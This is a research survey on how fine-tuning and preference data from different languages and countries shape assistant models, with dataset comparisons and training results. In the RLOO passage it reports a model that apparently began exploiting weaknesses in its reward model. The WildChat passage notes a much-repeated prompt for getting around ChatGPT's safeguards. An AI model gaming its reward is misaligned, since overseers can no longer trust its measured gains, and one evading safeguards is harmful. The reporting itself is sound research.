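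The training method is another possible explanation. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers on topics such as immigration, with one answer in favor and one against. Rewarding support for immigration with PPO didn't change a small Llama 3 model's probability of giving a supportive answer, and rewarding opposition lowered it by only 2 points. DPO raised it by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive. The researchers attribute the difference to PPO's penalty for drifting from the SFT model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. Starling was also trained with PPO, so it might have kept Mistral's preferences even if its prompts had been full of questions about countries.

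PPO is not always so inert, however. When Bhatia and colleagues used UltraFeedback, it raised support for action on climate change by 20 points.

There is also some evidence that it matters what the comparisons rank. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) follows two versions of the open OLMo 3 models through training. It reports that a preference for harmless options appeared at the DPO stage in the version whose comparisons ranked chat answers, but not in the version whose comparisons ranked reasoning. The two versions differed in other ways too, but this is roughly what one would expect from the explanation by Ryan and colleagues.

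The reward model's ranking of countries may come partly from pretraining. Christian and colleagues compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Llama-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Freedom" and a Gemma-based one to variations of "Love", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. Pretraining can therefore affect an assistant through both the policy and the reward model.

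### How much of this applies to InstructGPT

None of the nine models was trained on InstructGPT's prompts or comparisons. GPT-4 rather than people supplied the judgments for three of the four assistants. Ryan and colleagues compared finished models instead of training their own, and no two of those models differ only in the language of their prompts.

For dialects and languages, most of the change nevertheless came with SFT, which trains on example answers, rather than with the later training on comparisons. In Shen and colleagues' Llama 2 experiment, nearly all of the safety gap also appeared at SFT. Labelers wrote 89 percent of InstructGPT's SFT prompts, so if InstructGPT followed this pattern, their prompts and answers may have mattered more than the customers' prompts.

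Bhatia and colleagues found the same for opinions. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models on one of two SFT datasets and asked them 550 questions about contested topics. Training on WildChat, which consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised its probability of giving a supportive answer by 15 points. The datasets had similar leanings, with about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67 percent of those in Alpaca supportive.

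Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference tuning, using either UltraFeedback or Anthropic's published comparisons. Of all these experiments, the ones using Anthropic's comparisons are closest to the early data, because US crowdworkers wrote the prompts and chose the answers. Stances on abortion hardly moved with either dataset. The preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed in style, so the comparisons contained little information about opinions. The paper describes the effect of preference tuning in general as minimal, which is too strong for some of the UltraFeedback results, where support rose by up to 27 points on climate change and 18 on immigration.

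### National leanings and fixed answers

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) found larger changes after pretraining in how models judged international disputes. The study asked seven base models and their chat versions which of two countries had acted more justifiably, for example after one shot down the other's aircraft. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The three Western chat models shifted against China, and three of the four Chinese ones shifted in its favor. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had no significant preference, while its chat version favored China at odds of about 18 to 1.

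Six shifts in the expected direction among seven models could be chance (a probability of 12.5 percent). Bladon and Bent concede that the base models may have biases that their questions don't bring out. But the Qwen result is hard to dismiss, and it shows that training after pretraining can create a national slant where the test had found none. It doesn't show whether the prompts, the labelers or the company's rules were responsible.

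Ryan and colleagues found no similar shift toward Chinese public opinion in the older Qwen1.5. The two results are compatible, because a model's answers can favor China in a dispute and still be more like an American's on questions about religion or family.

Some habits clearly come from pretraining. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly. One always named the monarch, a butterfly best known in North America, and usually did so even when the question was about a picture for a birthday invitation. Vo and colleagues call a fixed answer "deep" if it survives such rewording and "shallow" if it doesn't. They counted both kinds at each stage of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, as a share of 4,442 questions:

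| Stage | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After SFT | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all later stages | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the deep habits were there before supervised fine-tuning. Later training mainly added shallow ones, which were also easier to remove with further training. Vo and colleagues did not examine culture separately. If American defaults behave like other fixed answers, those that persist however a user phrases the question probably date from pretraining and would be hard to remove with new preference prompts.

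### Changing only the language

A cleaner test of prompt language would keep the tasks the same and change only the language. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, did this for SFT in 220 training runs. They trained small Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on translated versions of the same mathematics problems or software commands, in up to ten languages. The table compares training on English alone with training on English and one other language:

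| Test language | Median gain, mathematics | Median gain, software commands | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 8.4 points | 9.3 points | 87.5% |
| Other non-English languages | 1.6 points | 3.4 points | 74.4% |
| English | 3.4 points | 0.9 points | 75.0% |

Models trained only on English thus did measurably worse, even in English, than models trained on more languages. But each added language came with another copy of the examples, so the multilingual models also saw more data, though no new problems. These tasks have definite answers, so the result may not hold for advice or storytelling.

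Results for general SFT data are less clear. Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SFT*, trained nine base models on a mixture in five European languages and, for comparison, on the source datasets in English. The multilingual version averaged higher on non-English tests in seven of the nine models. But its largest and most consistent advantage was in safety, and the researchers had also replaced unsafe example answers with safe ones. Without the safety test, it was ahead in only three models, or in eight if one question-answering test on which it did badly is also excluded.

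*Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), a Finnish project, provides the most direct comparison for preference tuning. After SFT on English alone, the model could follow Finnish instructions but gave fewer than half of its answers in Finnish. The researchers then applied DPO to a version that had SFT in both languages, using English preference pairs, Finnish pairs or both. English pairs improved the model's ability to follow Finnish instructions slightly more than Finnish pairs did, and using both was only marginally better. None of the three increased the share of answers in Finnish, presumably because both answers in each pair were in the same language.

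In this case, the language of the SFT examples mattered more than that of the comparisons. Alignment training does not always push a model toward English. *OLA* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 and OLMo models on prompts that mixed Korean and English. After SFT and preference tuning, the models answered in Korean more often, even when the user would have expected English.

In *Aligning to What?* (2025), changing the dialect of the comparisons had little effect. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite about 75,000 samples of Anthropic's data in African American English, then trained models on the result. The biases from pretraining persisted. A model trained only on the rewritten comparisons shifted toward African American English slightly more than one trained on both versions.

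What a model learned in pretraining also limits what better comparisons can achieve. *CARE* (2025) collected human preferences about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and used them for preference tuning. Average scores rose by up to 29 percent, but models that started with poor cultural knowledge gained little.

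## Collecting prompts from more languages and countries

Since 2023, volunteers, academic researchers and companies have built public datasets with prompts from a much wider range of people than OpenAI's early customers or Anthropic's US crowdworkers. Some projects widened only the group writing the prompts or only the group judging the answers. Participants across the projects were seldom typical of their countries.

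### Volunteers

OpenAssistant was an open project to give outside researchers the kind of data used to train ChatGPT, and more than 13,500 volunteers took part. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where people could write a prompt, reply to another person's prompt as the assistant, or rank several replies. Unlike InstructGPT's labelers, the volunteers mostly ranked answers written by other people. Such rankings are probably less useful for training a reward model, which has to score a model's answers.

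Writing prompts was so popular that the project used a lottery to choose which ones would get answers. When it published its data, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations still consisted of a single prompt. Prompts are evidently easy to collect from the public, but answers and rankings take more work.

OpenAssistant's *Dataset Card for OASST1* gives the number of messages in each of 35 languages. English accounts for 45 percent and Spanish for 27 percent. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large Spanish share to publicity from prominent people in the Spanish machine learning community. That publicity may also explain why there are 2,260 messages in Catalan and 947 in Basque, but only 666 in Arabic. Bengali has 82, slightly more than Esperanto's 59. The card lists no messages in Hindi or in any language of sub-Saharan Africa.

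Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, recruited speakers of particular languages for its Aya project. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project had 2,997 registered contributors in 119 countries. The contributors produced 204,114 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages, and only 2 percent of the pairs are in English. Of all contributions, 59 percent came from Asia and 27 percent from Africa.

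Small practical decisions affected who could take part. At first, contributors needed an account on the chat service Discord, which is unavailable or little used in some countries, so the organizers added a Google login. They also made the site work on phones, and 46 percent of users accessed it by phone.

Many of the prompts are native prompts about the writer's surroundings. One writer asks in Igbo how Igbo people celebrate the new yam festival, and another asks in Malay what nasi lemak is (rice cooked in coconut milk). A crowdworker in Ohio probably wouldn't think of either question or notice a wrong answer.

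Aya's main limitation for preference tuning is that each prompt has only one answer, so there are no rankings to train on. Developers can use the prompt-answer pairs directly for supervised fine-tuning, but for preference tuning they have to generate new answers and find a judge to compare them. Anugraha and colleagues did this when they used Aya prompts for DPO in a test of their AI judges.

### Why a few volunteers do most of the work

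Kilcher and colleagues found that a small number of users contributed a significant part of OpenAssistant's data. Aya had a median of 15 contributors per language. In 12 of its languages, the five most active people wrote everything. Zulu and Sindhi each had a single contributor.

This concentration is almost unavoidable when people choose how much to contribute. Suppose 90 of a project's 100 volunteers write five prompts each and never return, while the other ten each write 20 a week for half a year. Those ten produce 5,200 of the 5,650 prompts, or 92 percent. Aya set no quotas, and its contributors were active for five days on average, usually soon after joining. Both projects also had leaderboards, which encouraged the most active people to do even more.

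The number of people who speak a language has little to do with how much data it gets. Malagasy has more Aya data than any other language, with 14,597 pairs, while Kurdish has 79. Singh and colleagues don't know why some groups stayed motivated throughout the project, but they suggest it may reflect differences in free time, in attitudes to sharing data, and in how poorly people thought existing technology served their language.

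A single person's habits or mistakes can also have a large effect. One contributor made 3,684 submissions in English, Somali and Arabic, using an extract of text as the prompt and its continuation as the answer. Training on such pairs teaches a model to continue text, which a base model already does. Contributors reviewed one another's work, but when a language has only one active contributor, nobody else can review that person's submissions.

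Aya's contributors came from far more countries than Anthropic's, but Zulu speakers still get a model trained on one person's idea of a good Zulu answer. Anthropic's early comparisons had also come mostly from a few people.

### PRISM and the limits of English

Paying people gives researchers more control over who takes part and how much each person contributes. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a project led from the University of Oxford that recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. The participants were born in 75 countries, and all spoke English.

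Each participant was asked to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values, and two about a topic on which people in their community or country would disagree. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. The study instructed its 21 models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer. Participants also filled in a survey about themselves, and the published data, unlike Anthropic's, link every rating to an anonymous profile.

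Kirk and colleagues set quotas to balance the world's regions, but they also wanted samples that matched the British and American populations in age, sex and ethnicity. Each of these two samples needed at least 300 people, so the two countries supplied at least 40 percent of the participants. The researchers acknowledge that the whole sample leans White, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer multi-country preference dataset, also criticizes PRISM's Western lean.

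PRISM collected few prompts in languages other than English. A participant in Nairobi could bring up Kenyan politics, but not in Swahili, and Kenyans who speak only Swahili could not take part.

### What people in different places asked and preferred

Kirk and colleagues used a program to sort the opening prompts by topic. It placed 70 percent of them in 22 groups, such as religion, travel and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. For each topic *t* and group of people *g*, they calculated an overrepresentation factor:

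$$\text{factor} = \frac{N_{g,t}/N_t}{b_g}$$

Here *N<sub>t</sub>* is the number of prompts on the topic, *N<sub>g,t</sub>* is the number of those that the group wrote, and *b<sub>g</sub>* is the share of prompts expected from the group's size. If people born in Africa made up 10 percent of the sample but wrote 15 percent of the prompts about religion, the factor would be 1.5.

A separate statistical analysis considered several characteristics together, including region of birth, age, gender, ethnicity and religion, and found that some of them predicted topics. For example, people from every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. About 11 percent of the associations between characteristics and topics were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about 1 percent.

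But the differences were modest. Kirk and colleagues also looked at small clusters of nearly identical prompts. In 84 percent of them, the writers' backgrounds were at least as mixed as random sampling would produce. One cluster of prompts asking whether God exists came from seven religious and seven non-religious people. People in different countries evidently share many questions, at least when they speak English and researchers have asked them to discuss values.

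People can still have different preferences when they ask the same questions. In a ranking of 21 models by participants' ratings, Mistral 7B was seven places higher among participants from Africa than it was overall. A small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower in the United States. These shifts are uncertain, because the regional groups were small and even random samples of 100 participants gave quite different rankings of the leading models. People in one country often disagree too. In the US sample, the model most likely to be someone's first choice was the favorite only 45 percent of the time.

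The subject of the prompts also changed the rankings. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in those where participants could talk about anything, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the opposite. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on the public website Chatbot Arena, where more of the prompts are about practical tasks and programming. Participants disliked refusals and, to a lesser extent, phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Controversial questions are more likely to trigger such responses.

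PRISM's instructions steered two thirds of the conversations toward values and disagreement, so its prompts are not a sample of ordinary use. They are well suited to studying whether Kenyans and Canadians want different answers about religion, but they are less likely to include a practical question such as how to register for a Nigerian university entrance exam.

### Meta's five-country dataset

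Meta's Community Alignment dataset drew on more languages and more countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3,603 participants in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 comparisons, 66 percent of them in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi and the rest in English. Participants earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

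Participants chose the best of four answers. The researchers wrote some of the opening prompts, and the participants wrote the rest, along with every later message. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 fixed prompts, so their choices can be compared directly. In PRISM, only one person judged each prompt, so any difference between two people's ratings could be due to their different questions.

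*PLURAL* used only the Community Alignment prompts that participants had written themselves, which still left 53,988 rows for India and 32,648 for Brazil, compared with about 18,000 for each country in *PLURAL*'s own dataset. According to *PLURAL*, however, Meta told participants to write about something important to them or related to their values, as PRISM had done in some conversations, so everyday requests about local schools, taxes or transport may again be scarce.

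The five countries have about a quarter of the world's population, mostly because of India. None is in Africa, the Middle East, East Asia or Southeast Asia. All the languages except Hindi are European in origin, and all have more text available than Yoruba.

### Answers that differ enough to choose between

Recruiting a wider range of people helps little if the answers they see are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that mentions the comfort of faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, every participant has to choose a secular one, and the data will look as if nobody wanted a religious one.

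To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same everyday prompts to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models scored on average on the secular and "self-expression" side, which matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

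Developers usually get several answers by running a model repeatedly with some randomness. With this method, only 15 percent of sets of four contained an answer that reflected traditional values. If each answer has the same independent chance *p* of being traditional, then

$$1-(1-p)^4 = 0.15$$

and *p* is about 4 percent. For a 60 percent chance of at least one traditional answer, a participant would have to read about 23 answers to every prompt. The true number would be higher, because *p* varies between prompts and is close to zero for some of them.

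Zhang and colleagues found a much cheaper method, which was to ask one model for four responses "that represent diverse values" in a single reply. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent on average, and the share with an answer reflecting "survival" values rose from 30 to 53 percent. For the opening prompts in Community Alignment, Meta generated three answers this way and added an ordinary Llama answer as the fourth.

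The method relies on a model to represent other people's values, so it could produce stereotypes. It also doesn't supply facts the model lacks. If a model can't give the correct deadline for a Brazilian tax return, asking it for diverse answers may only produce four different wrong dates. But the method addresses a weakness of the early data that new prompts alone could not fix.

### Public chatbots

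Records of conversations on public websites provide prompts that people wrote for their own purposes. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. Between April 2023 and May 2024 they collected about a million conversations from roughly 205,000 internet addresses. English accounts for 53 percent of the exchanges, Chinese for 13 percent and Russian for 12 percent, and 68 languages appear in more than 100 prompts each.

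A public log copies the habits of whoever uses the site. The share of a language *ℓ* depends on its number of speakers *S*, the fraction *v* of them who visit, and the number of prompts *c* that each visitor sends:

$$\text{share of language } \ell = \frac{S_\ell\, v_\ell\, c_\ell}{\sum_k S_k\, v_k\, c_k}$$

Suppose one language has 40 million speakers, of whom one in 2,000 visits the site, and another has 240 million, of whom one in 100,000 visits. The site then gets 20,000 visitors who speak the first language and 2,400 who speak the second. If all visitors write prompts equally often, the site collects more than eight times as many in the smaller language.

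Zhao and colleagues ran WildChat on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, so they expect that many of its users worked in computing. Links on Reddit brought in others. Russia, China and Hong Kong together account for 30 percent of the data by location, compared with 22 percent for the United States. The service was free and required no account, which may have made it most attractive where people could not easily sign up with OpenAI. OpenAI's API did not support Russia in 2021. India is not among the nine places the researchers list, of which Canada has the smallest share, at 1.9 percent.

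Users' purposes also affected the data. Anonymity probably attracted people who wanted sexual content, and more than 10 percent of user messages were flagged as toxic by at least one of two automatic filters. One prompt for getting around ChatGPT's safeguards appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring such logs, showed a large group of WildChat prompts for writing instructions to the image generator Midjourney. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of similar size from another site, a distinctive group of prompts was about chemistry.

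The language shares of such logs differ just as much. Zhao and colleagues report that English makes up 78 percent of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 92 percent of ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. Since the three logs differ even though they all record chatbot conversations from roughly the same period, none is a reliable guide to what the world's users ask.

WildChat records each user's approximate location, so researchers can study a single country. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, identified 37,845 Australian conversations and classified most of them as work-related. The conversations were in several languages, so a developer who inferred country from language would attribute an Australian's question in Chinese to China.

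### Visitors who judge their own answers

Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, and Arena since January 2026) was built to collect rankings, which WildChat lacks. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one, or marks them as tied or both bad. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* explains that the voter also wrote the prompt. Someone in Kraków who asks about a Polish tax form may well know which answer is useful, and no company has to find and pay a Polish labeler.

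The site had collected over 240,000 votes when its founders described it in *Chatbot Arena*. LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 more recent comparisons, from April 17 to July 25, 2025. They cover 126 languages, but 52 percent are in English, 10 percent in Polish, 7 percent in Russian and 5 percent in Chinese.

Only about half a percent of the world's people speak Polish, so its share of the data is about 20 times its share of the world's population. The site may have become popular in Poland. The four largest languages account for 74 percent of the data, which leaves about 36,000 comparisons for the other 122 languages. That is about 300 each on average, though many must have far fewer.

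The same prompt almost never appears twice in Chatbot Arena with different pairs of models, so it is hard to tell whether Polish and American visitors have different tastes or just ask different questions. Community Alignment is better for telling these apart. Chatbot Arena's prompts are closer to ordinary use, although some visitors come to test models and not because they need an answer.

### Specialists and old prompts

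NVIDIA took prompts from public logs and paid more than 6,400 experts in 77 countries or regions to judge the answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons, covering general topics, science, programming and non-English requests. The non-English part has 8,063 comparisons in 13 languages, or 20 percent of the total. Chinese makes up 30 percent of that part, and Korean, French and Spanish about 10 percent each. Indonesian has the fewest comparisons, about 170. Arabic, Hindi, Bengali and all African languages are missing.

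Although the judges came from 77 countries, those who judged most of the data were concentrated in a few. For general questions in English, 57 percent of the judges were in the United States, 17 percent in Britain and 11 percent in Canada, so an Indian's question about family life would most likely go to an American. The science judges had nearly the same distribution. The judges of non-English answers were much more spread out, with the largest group, 13 percent, in China. Programming judges were also more international, with 20 percent in India and 15 percent in Egypt.

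Judges of non-English prompts had to be fluent in the prompt's language, so they did not need the translation services that some InstructGPT labelers had used. NVIDIA also told them to penalize answers in the wrong language, which the early comparisons of English answers had not covered. The judges still had to explain their choices in English, which excluded, for example, fluent Vietnamese speakers who could not write English.

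NVIDIA took the non-English prompts from ShareGPT, whose conversations date from before April 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that people then sent simpler requests in other languages because ChatGPT was weaker in them. If so, an early model's weakness narrowed the range of prompts available for training later models, much as Hashimoto and colleagues' simulated system lost the users it served badly. Hiring better judges doesn't correct this, because they only rank answers to the prompts that were collected.

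The quality checks may also have removed some cultural disagreement. Three to five people scored each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and NVIDIA kept the three scores that agreed most. If those still differed by more than two points, it discarded the pair as too subjective or poorly judged. If two Mexicans gave a pair of Spanish answers −2 and a Spaniard gave it 2, the scores would differ by four points and NVIDIA would discard the pair, even though it may show where Mexican and Spanish preferences differ.

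NVIDIA also left out programming questions in languages other than English, and requests that might be unsafe. The dataset therefore can't help a model explain Python in Korean or recognize a dangerous request in Indonesian.

### What the datasets still lack

The table compares the seven datasets. The language figures are shares of messages, prompt–answer pairs, conversational exchanges or comparisons, depending on the dataset:

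| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who judged the answers | Languages | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers, who mostly ranked human answers | 35; 45% English, 27% Spanish | Hindi, sub-Saharan African languages |
| Aya | Volunteers | Nobody ranked answers; volunteers reviewed single ones | 65; 2% English | Comparisons; enough writers in some languages |
| PRISM | 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries | The same people | 99% English | People who don't speak English |
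| Community Alignment | Researchers and 3,603 paid participants in five countries | The same participants | 5; 34% English | Africa, the Middle East, East and Southeast Asia |
| WildChat | Users of a free chatbot | Nobody | 68; 53% English, 13% Chinese, 12% Russian | Comparisons; people who never found the site |
| Chatbot Arena, 2025 release | Visitors to the site | The same visitors | 126; 52% English, 10% Polish | More than a few comparisons in most languages |
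| HelpSteer3-Preference | Earlier ChatGPT users | Over 6,400 paid judges in 77 countries or regions | English and 13 others; about 80% English | Recent non-English prompts; Arabic, Hindi, African languages |

Small differences between these shares mean little, because each share depends on how researchers count. Zhao and colleagues classify 56 percent of OpenAssistant as English, compared with 45 percent in the project's own figures. They used a version with fewer conversations and counted exchanges instead of messages.

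At least 96 percent of the InstructGPT prompts were in English, and all the datasets except PRISM have a far smaller share. But only in PRISM, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena did people compare model answers to questions they had written themselves. PRISM is almost entirely in English, Community Alignment covers five languages, and the mix in Chatbot Arena depends on which languages its visitors use. Public data of this kind still lacks a large set of Yoruba or Javanese questions whose writers also judged the answers.

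Combining datasets could fill some gaps. A developer could take Aya's Yoruba prompts, generate varied answers with Meta's method, and pay Yoruba speakers to rank them as NVIDIA did for Korean. The obstacles would be cost and the quality of the answers, since ranking two poor Yoruba answers would be of little use.

### What the large developers disclose

Public datasets show that prompts can be collected from more languages and countries, but not what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta now use to train their assistants. Of the four, Meta has given the most detail about a recent collection, Community Alignment, including the participants' countries, languages and pay. But Zhang and colleagues present it as a resource for research and don't say whether Meta trained its products on it.

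Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, either directly or through vendors, so human judgments remained valuable even to companies with the strongest models. This observation doesn't cover how many of the specialists work in Hindi or how many live outside the United States.

OpenAI's most specific recent figures on language and country are from 2024 and cover GPT-4o's outside red teamers. The people who write training prompts and rank answers may be a very different group. Public breakdowns of that group by language or country are hard to find for current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

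The companies were more open in 2022, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published some information about their workers. Their current data could be much more international, since their assistants now have users in many countries, but outsiders have no good way to check. The companies could publish the figures without exposing anyone's identity or prompts, as NVIDIA did with a single table of its judges' locations.

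## Whether broader preference data improves the models

A developer who wants a better assistant for Turkish or Hausa speakers can translate English prompts, pay native speakers to write new ones, or rely on transfer from English with little or no new human data. Researchers have reported gains from all three since 2024, but most of their experiments used translated test requests, which can't show what native prompts would add.

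### Translating English prompts

Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, tested how the number of languages in preference tuning affects a model. They started from Cohere's Aya 23 8B, which had been pretrained and supervised fine-tuned in 23 languages but not preference-tuned. They machine-translated about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT into the other 22 languages.

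For the comparisons, one Cohere model answered each prompt in the prompt's language. A second model, which was good mainly at English, answered in English, and the translation model translated its answer. Cohere's reward model then ranked the two answers. An earlier project, Okapi, had relied much more heavily on translation, and its models did worse than multilingual models that had no preference tuning. Dang and colleagues suspect poor translations were the cause.

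They used two training methods, DPO and a simpler alternative to PPO called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). In their RLOO runs, the model wrote two answers, *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, to each prompt *x*. Training then adjusted the model's parameters *θ* in this direction:

$$(R_1-R_2)\,\nabla_\theta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)-\log \pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)\big]$$

*R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the rewards for the two answers. The adjustment makes the answer with the higher reward more likely and the other less likely, in proportion to the difference in reward. As in the reward model's loss, a language offset cancels when both answers are in the same language.

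GPT-4 Turbo compared the tuned models' answers with those of the original Aya 23 on 200 requests per language. It could also call a tie, so a win rate below 50 percent can still be an improvement. The table shows wins and losses averaged over the 23 languages, in percent:

| Training prompts | DPO: wins / losses | RLOO: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 in English | 43.3 / 40.6 | 46.4 / 38.9 |
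| 50,000 in five languages | 43.8 / 39.1 | 54.4 / 35.8 |
| 50,000 in 23 languages | 47.0 / 37.1 | 54.0 / 38.0 |
| 230,000 in 23 languages | 50.2 / 39.0 | 53.4 / 37.0 |

All the RLOO runs used the same reward model, so the first three differ only in the language of the policy's prompts. Replacing most of the English prompts with translations into four other languages raised the lead over the original model from 7.5 to 18.6 points. Spreading the same number of prompts over 23 languages brought no further gain on these requests, but raised the win rate on a summarization test from 65.1 to 70.7 percent.

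The five languages were English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese. In the 18 languages left out of training, the model won 54.9 percent of the comparisons and lost 35.5 percent. The averages imply that it won only about 53 percent in the five languages it had trained on, so training on prompts in a language gave that language no visible advantage. After training on English alone, the model won 46.3 percent and lost 39.3 percent in the other 22 languages. Training on several languages seems to have mattered more than including every language, at least among those that Aya 23 had already learned before preference tuning. The experiment doesn't show what would happen in Yoruba, which is not one of the 23.

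The RLOO win rate in English also rose, from 47.5 to 55.5 percent, when the training data covered five languages, even though it included only a fifth as many English prompts. With 200 test requests, some of that difference could be chance.

The DPO results are harder to interpret because adding languages also changed the kind of comparison. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower in 91 percent of the non-English pairs, so those pairs also taught the model not to write like a translation. The English pairs contained no translated answers.

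More prompts did not always help. The RLOO run with 230,000 prompts got much worse after half a pass through the data, and the table shows the run at its best point. Dang and colleagues suspect that the model had begun to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, which may be more common outside English.

The test requests contain nothing specific to a culture or place, so they can't show whether the model can give correct local information, such as a Turkish tax deadline. Dang and colleagues also acknowledge that the ShareGPT prompts came disproportionately from Western users.

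### Harmful prompts from native speakers

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), a team that overlaps with theirs, collected prompts that translation would miss. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, they paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts in each language. The writers marked each prompt as "global" if people anywhere would recognize the harm, or "local" if recognizing it required knowledge of a culture or its history. One global example is a question in Spanish about how many laundry detergent pods a person would have to eat to die. A local example is a question in Filipino about why the Badjao, an Indigenous group in the Philippines, should not receive an education.

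About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local, ranging from 19 percent in Arabic to 49 percent in Filipino.

Native speakers contributed much less to the training data than to the collection. For each language, the researchers took 50 global and 50 local prompts and had a Cohere model write variations. Two models answered them, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety examples, which the researchers mixed with 30,000 general ones translated from UltraFeedback.

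They trained an early version of Aya 23 8B in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The share of harmful answers fell by 54.7 percent on a translated safety test, and the model beat its starting version on 71 percent of general requests. The researchers also trained versions on only one kind of harm. GPT-4 judged the answers to the native speakers' prompts, with these harmful shares in percent. The first row is recalculated from the published reductions:

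| Safety prompts in training | Local harms | Global harms |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26 | 36 |
| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

Training on global harms clearly reduced local ones too, which supports transfer. Training on local prompts alone worked best against both local and global harms. That seems to favor native knowledge, but native knowledge would not explain why adding global prompts removed the advantage. After supervised fine-tuning without DPO, the three versions were within a point of one another on local harms, so the large advantage of local prompts may be partly due to chance in a single DPO run.

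The average also obscures a failure in French. When training included both kinds of prompts, harmful answers in French fell by 32 percent overall, but harmful answers to local prompts increased. Aakanksha and colleagues do not identify the cause. A test with only translated prompts would have shown only the improvement.

Native speakers then checked a sample of the answers and judged about twice as many harmful as GPT-4 did. They rated 56.7 percent of the starting model's answers harmful, compared with GPT-4's 30.8 percent. For the DPO model, the figures fell to 30.5 and 14.4 percent. The published agreement rates don't separate local from global harms, so they can't show whether GPT-4 missed mostly the local ones.

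### Preferences from particular countries

There is some evidence that local judgments add information about ordinary preferences. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026), a reward model further trained on one country's preferences outperformed the global model it started from. Giving some comparisons more weight than others improved the result further in six of seven countries. Keeping only the comparisons on which the country disagreed with the global preference made the result slightly worse on average. Evidently a reward model also needs examples of preferences that people in the country share with everyone else.

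Small additions may help too. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) added just 30 comparisons per country from a new Arabic dataset to CARE, the earlier collection of Chinese, Arab and Japanese preferences. DPO on the combined set led to higher scores on an English-language cultural test than DPO on CARE alone. The paper concludes that the content of the new comparisons mattered, not just their number. But the combined set was larger, so replacing some of CARE's comparisons would have been a stricter test.

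Training on cultural data does not always improve a model. Sahu and colleagues took an assistant that had already been through supervised fine-tuning and trained it further on examples rich in cultural content. Its score rose by 0.2 points on NormAd, a test of social norms, but fell by 0.8 on BLEnD, a test of everyday knowledge in different countries, and by 5.0 on the multilingual math test MGSM. They warn that small cultural datasets can make a model forget other skills. The further training was also supervised fine-tuning, so preference tuning on the same material might have done less damage.

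The Community Alignment project's strong training result did not come from its own comparisons. Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose answers that fit a given value, such as traditional or secular. When the answers were sampled in the usual way, Llama models fine-tuned on these choices beat their original versions only about as often as chance. When one model wrote four deliberately different answers to each prompt, win rates rose to roughly 70 to 90 percent.

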